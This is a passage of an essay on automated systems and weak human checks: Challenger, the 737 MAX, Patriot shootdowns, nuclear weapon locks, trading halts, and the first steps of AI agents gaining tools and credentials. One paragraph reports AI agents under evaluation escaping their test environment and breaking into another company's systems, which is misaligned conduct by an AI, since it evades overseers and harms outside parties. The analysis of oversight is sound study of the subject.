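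The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate was therefore about 12 percent, or one disaster in every eight or nine flights. The real rate was probably lower, but the safe flights alone could not rule out a rate that high.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident also did little to settle a disagreement inside NASA. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 percent under the engineers' estimate and almost 100 percent under the managers'. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should therefore still have given the engineers' figure a 44 percent chance after all 24 flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights,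 or 1 in 68.

For long runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure with no other evidence, which would have taken about 33,000 years at its 1985 rate of nine flights a year. Airliners fly far more often, but they have to be far safer. A new model that had made 200,000 flights without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as 1 in 67,000 flights. If every crash killed everyone on board, that would be about 200 times the risk of death per boarding that Barnett and Reig Torra estimated for 2018–22.

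The calculation favors the organization because it assumes that the risk stays the same. Successful launches in warm weather were weak evidence that a launch in freezing weather would be safe, and tests of the 0.6-degree MCAS were weak evidence about the 2.5-degree version. Counting only safe landings also leaves out the damaged seals that engineers had found after several of the 24 flights.

### The argument about AI companies

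Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies developing the most advanced AI face the same conditions. They identify four mechanisms in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX:

- **Production pressure:** AI companies race one another, and the United States competes with China, so people treat safety work as something that slows them down.
- **False assurance from past success:** companies take good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
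- **Structural secrecy:** safety teams, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Weak independent oversight:** companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company could complete every safety process it has and still drift towards disaster. The 737 MAX case supports this, since the auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed their processes. Among other remedies, Barkett and colleagues propose that companies answer safety objections in writing, and that each stage of a release go ahead only if there is evidence that it is safe, rather than whenever nobody has proved it dangerous.

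The paper is more persuasive about how drift works than about whether AI companies are drifting. It admits that it has no "smoking gun" and that its evidence, such as safety researchers resigning and companies rewriting their safety policies, would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. It uses three disasters chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how often these conditions end in failure. The paper also concedes that AI companies know and talk much more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did, and that an AI model's faults are harder to inspect than a worn seal.

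One of their examples could support either reading. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on the incident, as a company that learns from its mistakes would. But NASA's engineers also documented the erosion of the O-rings. Publishing a report matters less than whether a company then fixes the fault or decides to accept it.

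### Seeing drift before the accident

A critic can object that drift is a story people tell after a disaster, when they know which of many small compromises mattered. Barkett and colleagues largely accept this, but they suggest a test that does not need a disaster. Researchers could collect every revision of the companies' safety policies and check what happened before each one. Revisions should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if standards are eroding.

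Timing alone would not show whether new evidence or competition led a company to loosen a rule, because a company learns most about a model shortly before releasing it, which is also when competitive pressure is greatest. If companies stated in advance what evidence would justify loosening a rule, outsiders could better check whether they had that evidence when they loosened it.

Boeing could have found some evidence of drift well before the crashes. In April 2016, comparing the approved design of MCAS with the certification plans would have shown that the plans did not describe its low-speed function. A rule requiring Boeing to reopen an automatic function's safety analysis whenever the function was given more power would have forced someone to make this comparison. Boeing could also have fed MCAS a false reading in a simulator to check the claim that it would then shut down. A gap between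 documents and design means that nobody has established that the current version is safe, though it does not show that an accident is coming.

NASA had useful evidence too. The presidential commission counted three launches at temperatures below 61°F, all with damaged O-rings, and 21 warmer ones, four of which had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 2,024, or less than 2 percent. The engineers and managers had these records the night before the launch, but when they discussed temperature, they looked mainly at the flights with damage and left out the many warm launches with undamaged O-rings.

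## Why a human approver is often a weak check

Boeing accepted a single sensor for MCAS partly because it counted on pilots to correct a malfunction within about four seconds. Organizations approve many dangerous links on a similar assumption that a person will catch the machine's mistakes, which sounds most convincing when there is a human in the loop.

Having a human approver reassures the public as well as officials. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gave as one reason for keeping operators that "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component." For some 20 years, American rules required "positive human control" over weapons such as Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that nobody clearly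 defined the phrase, and that decision makers thought they had met the requirement even if human control meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The promise of human approval can also become a reason to leave a known fault unfixed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that Patriot's developers knew the system sometimes misclassified what its radar detected. They assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether operators could.

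### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators whatever tasks remain. These tend to be the rare, hard cases, and automation takes away the routine work that would have kept operators in practice for them.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for years may have become inexperienced again. When that person takes over, it is hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is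 no time for that in an emergency.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and FirstEnergy's operators did not notice when theirs failed in 2003. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

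Her most serious objection is that even an alert, well-practised operator "has been given an impossible task." If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information, and do so faster, than a person can, no person can check that decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether it looks acceptable, using the same human judgement that the designer thought inadequate for making it.

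Bainbridge still wanted to keep people involved. She suggested regular periods of manual control or practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She suspected that the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act. For processes that can fail within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

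### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic control, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, who had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, the Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track everything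 else in the sky had "atrophied".

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew of a nearby Patriot battery saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them on their display. The Tornado's descent met the computer's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because programmers had based them on types from all over the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without alerting its crew, and the battery had not received the codes for a second type of query. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

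The Ministry of Defence says the crew had "about one minute" to decide, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

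Commanders responded by adding a human check. Batteries could stay in automatic mode but had to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which made him a good example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

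The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so these mistakes were rare per sortie, but they made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements. Trusting the software made sense for a heavy missile attack, but much less sense when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

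The board's remedy was to give operators more control. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, doubts that better crews alone would have helped much, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the machine. He blames a development process that sought users' feedback only when it was too late to change the design. His argument is persuasive in the Tornado case, where the operators had almost no information except the symbol, but less so in the F/A-18 case, where an officer who remembered which mode the batteries were in could have prevented the launch.

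The Patriot system, as the Army used it in 2003, fits the definition of a reckless link. Operational tests had already shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Using narrower criteria to identify Iraqi missiles would have been a practical alternative.

### What Petrov had

In September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov also received a false warning from a machine. Satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls sitting frozen for a few seconds while the siren howled. He then telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

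He had several things that the Patriot crew lacked. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, although he knew that every second mattered. Radar operators, a separate source of evidence, told him they had registered no missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he also expected the United States to start a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. The Patriot crew had no such reason for doubt, since a single anti-radiation missile is a plausible attack on a radar.

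Petrov also knew the warning system well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and says the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He became more suspicious when the alert passed 28 or 29 checks without difficulty. Forden and colleagues think the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

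Waiting was also less dangerous for Petrov than for a crew who thought a missile was about to hit them. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the warning, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. The claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore an exaggeration, but nobody could be sure what his superiors would have done with a confirmed warning.

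Stanislav Petrov's case is weak evidence that human approval is reliable. He told the BBC that he had put the odds that the warning was real at 50–50, and that his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, the check depended on who was on duty that night.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. One way to measure it is to count how often people abandon a correct judgement after a machine gives them a wrong one (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026).

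Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and the error rate was high, so these percentages do not show how often doctors follow a real product's mistakes.

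In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. A short course on an AI system could therefore make an approver trust it more without making them much better at spotting its errors.

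*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, and it concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk. But the cadets did not believe that a missile was coming at them, and they had not spent years watching a system that is nearly always right.

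The wider evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Most of the strong effects came from online workers with no stake in the task, or from experts doing unfamiliar work. Experts doing work close to their real jobs showed much weaker effects or none, which makes the radiologists an important exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

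Fewer experiments have tested current language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. These models write fluently and confidently, which may make their mistakes more convincing, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the model do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check.

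### How much a reviewer adds

Suppose that a machine makes one error in 1,000 cases and a person reviews every case. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, one error in 2,000 cases gets through. If the reviewer follows the machine 95 percent of the time when it is wrong, the rate is

0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, or about one in 1,053.

The reviewer has then removed only one error in twenty. A second reviewer with the same habits would help little. Even if the two worked independently, about 90 percent of the errors would get past both, and people who look at the same screen are seldom independent.

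Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct outputs. Let p be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The combined error rate is

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f.

If an automated system makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 outputs and a human reviewer catches half of those errors, but also wrongly rejects 1 in 500 correct outputs, the combined error rate rises to about 1 in 400, which is worse than having no reviewer. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. In missile defence they may be, since a wrong rejection can let a warhead through. A reviewer is much more useful where a wrong rejection only causes a short delay, as is often the case with a bank payment or an AI agent's next command.

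The greatest danger is overestimating the share of errors a reviewer will catch. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 cases. A designer who expects the reviewer to catch 99 percent of those errors will predict one failure in 100,000 cases, and may approve a link on that basis. If the reviewer catches only 5 percent, failures will be 95 times as common as predicted. The designer would have done better to require a machine that errs once in 10,000 cases, even with no reviewer.

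Improving the machine can also weaken the reviewer, because people get less practice at spotting errors as errors become rarer. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50 to 5 percent as a result. Uncaught errors fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,053. The link is about five times safer, but nearly all its safety now depends on the machine.

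Organisations can estimate c by giving reviewers cases that the organisation knows the machine got wrong. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often during real work, because operators would stop trusting it, but testing in a simulator avoids that problem. The tests are best run before a system enters service, since ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of a weapon are largely fixed by then. The Army could have shown Patriot crews a friendly aircraft marked as a missile, given them a minute to decide, and counted how many fired.

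## Dangerous links that were refused, removed or made safer

An operator with a minute to overrule a machine is a weak safeguard, but designers can also build safeguards into the link itself, such as making it wait for a code or compare two sensors before it acts. Governments and companies have often done this, occasionally before a disaster forced them to. These cases are the best evidence for Pinker's view that people who build powerful technology are careful about what they connect it to.

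### Locks on nuclear weapons

In December 1960, members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases in Europe. They saw allied aircraft ready to take off at the first warning, with allied pilots in the cockpits and American nuclear bombs on board. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. One sentry said he would shoot any pilot who took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist travelling with the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

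Agnew had already heard about a better device. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces it to a safety switch. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, had built sensors that kept a warhead safe until they detected the motion of a real flight. Demolition charges never fly, so the engineers invented a switch for them that closed only when it received a set series of electrical pulses from outside. Agnew realised that if only senior commanders knew the series, nobody else could use the weapon.

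The armed services resisted permissive action links. The underlying difficulty, as Feaver (2017) told the Senate, is that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, and measures that help with one requirement can hurt the other. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. According to Stevens, some official studies concluded that guards were enough. The services even insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link".

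In a memo included in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, answered the military's objection to the locks. He thought they were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. In an emergency, headquarters could give the combination to the American officer guarding a weapon, which would restore the existing level of readiness. Wiesner admitted that the locks could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group had seized, but he expected them to stop a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops.

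On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options for putting locks on nuclear weapons, even though nobody had yet fired one without authority. It covered the weapons of both American and allied forces in NATO, and was expected to cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. The policy lasted, but the work took longer than planned. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the defence secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no locks.

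The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility study was ready. The Minuteman missiles later received coded launch panels. According to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), McNamara believed that the locks were working, but the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros, which every crew knew.

The Air Force denied this to Congress. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition says that the switches will normally be at 00000000, and its launch checklist has no step for changing them. A 1978 edition tells crews to insert an unlock code. The Strategic Air Command had wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would then need to nap on duty. Napping would have broken the rule that two people must always watch each other, so in 1977 the command installed panels that needed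 a code from higher authority. The missiles got real locks 15 years after Kennedy ordered them for NATO weapons, largely because the locks helped to cut staff costs.

Stevens describes a similar compromise with the B61-5, a bomb for F-4 fighters in Europe. One of its two main safety devices needed a signal that the ageing aircraft could not send in flight. He wanted the loading crew to send the signal at the last practicable moment. The Air Force instead bypassed the device when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert without that protection.

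### Halts, price bands and checks on orders

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The halts cause traders some delay, but exchanges have kept them and used them four times in March 2020.

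After the flash crash of 2010, regulators added price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. A share averaging $40 can therefore trade only between $38 and $42, which rules out sales at one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

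A trading pause can also weaken the kind of feedback that portfolio insurance created. If each further fall is 0.8 times the size of the last, a 4 percent shock ends in a total fall of 20 percent. If the pause brings in enough buyers to cut that ratio to 0.5, the same shock ends in a total fall of 8 percent.

A badly designed halt can raise k, because traders who expect it hurry to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. The two limits were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the scheme.

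Regulators also required checks on the link between traders and exchanges. Some brokers gave customers "naked" access, which WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) describes as sending orders to an exchange without checking them first, even though the broker was legally responsible for them. A broker that added checks would slow its customers down and might lose them to a rival. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) removed the advantage of skipping checks by requiring every broker to have controls. JD Supra adds that the checks must be automatic, happen before the trade, and cover the broker's own trading too.

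The SEC had proposed this rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, so it too was more than a reaction to disaster. It is still in force, but firms have not always followed it. A year after it took effect, Knight Capital lost $460 million. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, still lists firms without reasonable limits on orders.

### A slower exchange

IEX, a trading venue founded by critics of high-frequency trading, tried to slow the race for speed without waiting for a rule. It delays every incoming order and outgoing message by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The delay protects orders whose price follows the best prices on other exchanges, because IEX updates those orders at once when prices move, while a sniper's order is still waiting. Races on the London exchange most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, so 350 is usually more than enough.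 An ordinary quote at a fixed price isn't protected, because the owner's cancellation is delayed as long as the sniper's order.

Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS all opposed IEX's application to become a full exchange, Fortune (2016) reports. Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange* says the process took ten months, five amendments and nearly 450 comment letters. The SEC approved IEX's built-in delay in June 2016, but first it had to reinterpret a requirement that quotes be immediately available.

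The early results were good. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* describes a study in which an SEC economist, writing in a personal capacity, found that spreads narrowed in the shares where the delay was likely to matter most. WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reports that three other exchanges applied to introduce delays or similar order types within a year. One of them, NYSE American, dropped its delay in 2019. IEX has kept its own but handles only a few percent of American share trading. A firm can evidently refuse to race and survive if enough customers want what it offers, but IEX's refusal hasn't stopped anyone else from racing.

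### Grid standards after 2003

The Northeast blackout of 1965 led American utilities to set up a reliability council, but its standards were voluntary. The much larger blackout of 2003 finally persuaded Congress to make standards enforceable. The first 83 became mandatory in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Utilities can pass the cost of compliance on to customers.

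A later standard dealt with the relays that had spread both blackouts by disconnecting healthy lines. On major lines, a relay must now tolerate 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating, even if the voltage falls to 85 percent of normal. Suppose the 345 kV line in the earlier example has a rating of 2,000 amperes. The relay must then stay connected at

(0.85 × 345,000/√3) / (1.5 × 2,000) ≈ 56 ohms.

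The old setting of 75 ohms would break the rule. With a setting below 56 ohms, the line would have stayed in service at 72 ohms, the value at which it was disconnected in the example.

The standards remain in force, but they have not ended cascading blackouts. In September 2011 a blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico after relays disconnected overloaded transformers. This time regulators had the legal power to impose penalties, and one utility, the Imperial Irrigation District, agreed to a $12 million settlement. Large blackouts are too rare to show how many the standards have prevented.

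### Grounding and redesigning the 737 MAX

After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, and dozens of other countries followed before the FAA did.

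This time the FAA kept every approval connected with MCAS for itself instead of delegating any, according to AVweb. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a separate panel of independent experts who evaluated the redesign. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX return to service* reports that the review took 20 months.

FAA (2020) lists three faults in the original MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, repeated its commands and had too much power over the stabilizer. Boeing says the new version compares both sensors, activates only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column alone. If the sensors disagree by too much, MCAS stays off.

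Requiring both sensors to agree makes MCAS unavailable more often. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. The old MCAS, which used one sensor, would act on a false reading that often. The new one would do so only if both sensors were wrong in the same way, which would happen on at most one flight in 10 billion if they failed independently. But it would be unavailable on about one flight in 50,000, twice as often as a single sensor would fail. This is an excellent tradeoff for MCAS because airline pilots hardly ever need it. The same tradeoff is much harder for designers of a nuclear weapon, who also have to worry about the weapon not working.

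Several sensors can fail from the same cause. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, killing seven people. Water had frozen in two of its three angle-of-attack sensors after workers rinsed the aircraft incorrectly, and the computers rejected the correct readings from the third.

### When the machine should take over

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has an automatic link that takes control from pilots far more forcefully than MCAS did, and it saves their lives. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then hands back control. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are useless to a pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn. Popular Science describes two such pilots whom the software saved over Nevada within about six months.

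*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why pilots accepted the system. Its designers required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, to not interfere with the mission, and to avoid collisions. To apply the second rule, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers measured the time between that moment and the last moment at which a maximum pull-up would still clear the ground. The system acts only within this interval, which they called the "nuisance budget".

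Earlier designers had used height instead of time. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft diving vertically loses 375 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 5 degrees loses about 33 metres. A height limit high enough for the dive would constantly interrupt low flying.

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and two arrows on their display move together as it prepares to act. MCAS gave pilots no such cue, and its makers had left MCAS out of the manual. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose opinions may differ from those of ordinary squadron pilots. The researchers also warn that a pilot who trusts Auto GCAS too much might fly more recklessly.

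The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably as of a later date. The laboratory says that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75 percent of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of those crashes. These figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

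Caution about automation did harm here. A version of the system flew successfully in 1998, but the Air Force did not start fitting it until 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year, as the work was beginning. According to NLR, the prospect of saving money finally won acceptance for the technology.

### Can an organization outrun a normal accident?

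Perrow's theory implies that safeguards can reduce serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems but never rule them out. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying organizations that seemed to do better than the theory implies. The work began at Berkeley, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, the group studied air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a California electricity company with a nuclear plant.

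On the carriers, they found that authority moved during busy periods to whoever understood the problem best, whatever their rank, and that even junior sailors could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. Sailors could be praised for admitting mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might suck it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

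The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He respectfully describes the high-reliability view as the belief that organizations can be "significantly more rational and effective" than individuals, in a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019). He found many near misses in the archives, including some that the safeguards had caused, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to support this view.

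During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Sagan describes a bomber that the Air Force kept circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to guard against false alarms. If contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion. If one had destroyed the base, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack, because they would have lost the radar and the bomber together, exactly as they expected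 in an attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed organizations could be free of failure, and had only described how some came surprisingly close. Sagan's critics can point out that people caught every error. But 30 years without an accidental war are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly risk of almost 10 percent, so the good outcome alone does little to settle the dispute.

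Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. They also distinguish reliability from safety. A component can work exactly as specified and still cause a disaster, as the original MCAS software did. Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are easier to reconcile if they describe different kinds of work. An aircraft carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and learns from each mistake, while a nuclear command can only rehearse its most important task. High-reliability research therefore supports Pinker where practice is frequent, while Sagan's evidence counts against him where a single failure could leave no chance to learn from it.

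### When restraint held

In several of the successes, a single authority had the power to refuse. Kennedy could impose weapon locks on his own armed services, and the Soviet high command could reject a fully automatic version of Perimeter. Officials can later reverse such decisions, as they did with McNamara's decision against warning satellites. The decisions can also fail without anyone openly reversing them. McNamara had full authority over the Minuteman force but apparently didn't know that its unlock code was all zeros. When an organization has resisted an order, someone outside it needs to check that the order is being carried out.

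Among competing firms, rules that bound every rival did more than individual restraint. The market access rule and the grid standards changed what whole industries had to do, while IEX changed only trading on its own exchange. But the rules applied only where the regulator had authority. The grid standards, for example, did not cover the owners of the Virginia data centres that disconnected together in 2024.

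Visible losses often prompted action, but not always the right action. The 1965 blackout exposed the danger of badly set relays, and the same weakness spread the 2003 blackout. The MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people. Sometimes people acted without waiting for a loss. Kennedy's locks and the market access rule were both introduced before the disasters they were meant to prevent. Those two cases matter most for nuclear weapons and other systems where waiting to learn from the first failure would be too dangerous.

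Inexpensive alternatives helped when they cost the decision-makers little. Kennedy's locks cost little compared with the weapons they protected, and the Air Force accepted real Minuteman codes once the codes allowed it to employ fewer crews. Boeing's tanker already had a safer version of MCAS, but Boeing's managers had resisted features that might require simulator training for the MAX. The FAA required that training after the crashes.

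## How AI agents were given access to working systems

For both Kennedy's weapon locks and Boeing's two-sensor redesign, an owner could decide to add the safeguard. With AI agents, such an owner is often harder to find. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools and accounts, and it can connect systems that nobody planned to connect. People gave agents this ability in little more than three years, mostly because more access made the agents more useful.

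### Tools, credentials and permission

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot delete a file or send an email. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. A tool is an ordinary program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The software around the model reads the request, runs the program and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request, and the process repeats until it finishes the task.

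Many tools also need credentials. A company that hosts databases, for instance, will carry out a command only if it comes with a password or a token, a string of characters that programs use in place of a password. The company usually can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent the command.

The software that runs an agent normally has a setting that determines whether the user must approve every action, some actions or none. The automated link is complete once the agent has a tool that can change something, a credential that the other system accepts, and permission to act without asking. A user can set all of this up in a few minutes.

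### From the chat window to unattended work

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could write an email or a program, but a person had to copy the text elsewhere to use it, which gave them a chance to read it first.

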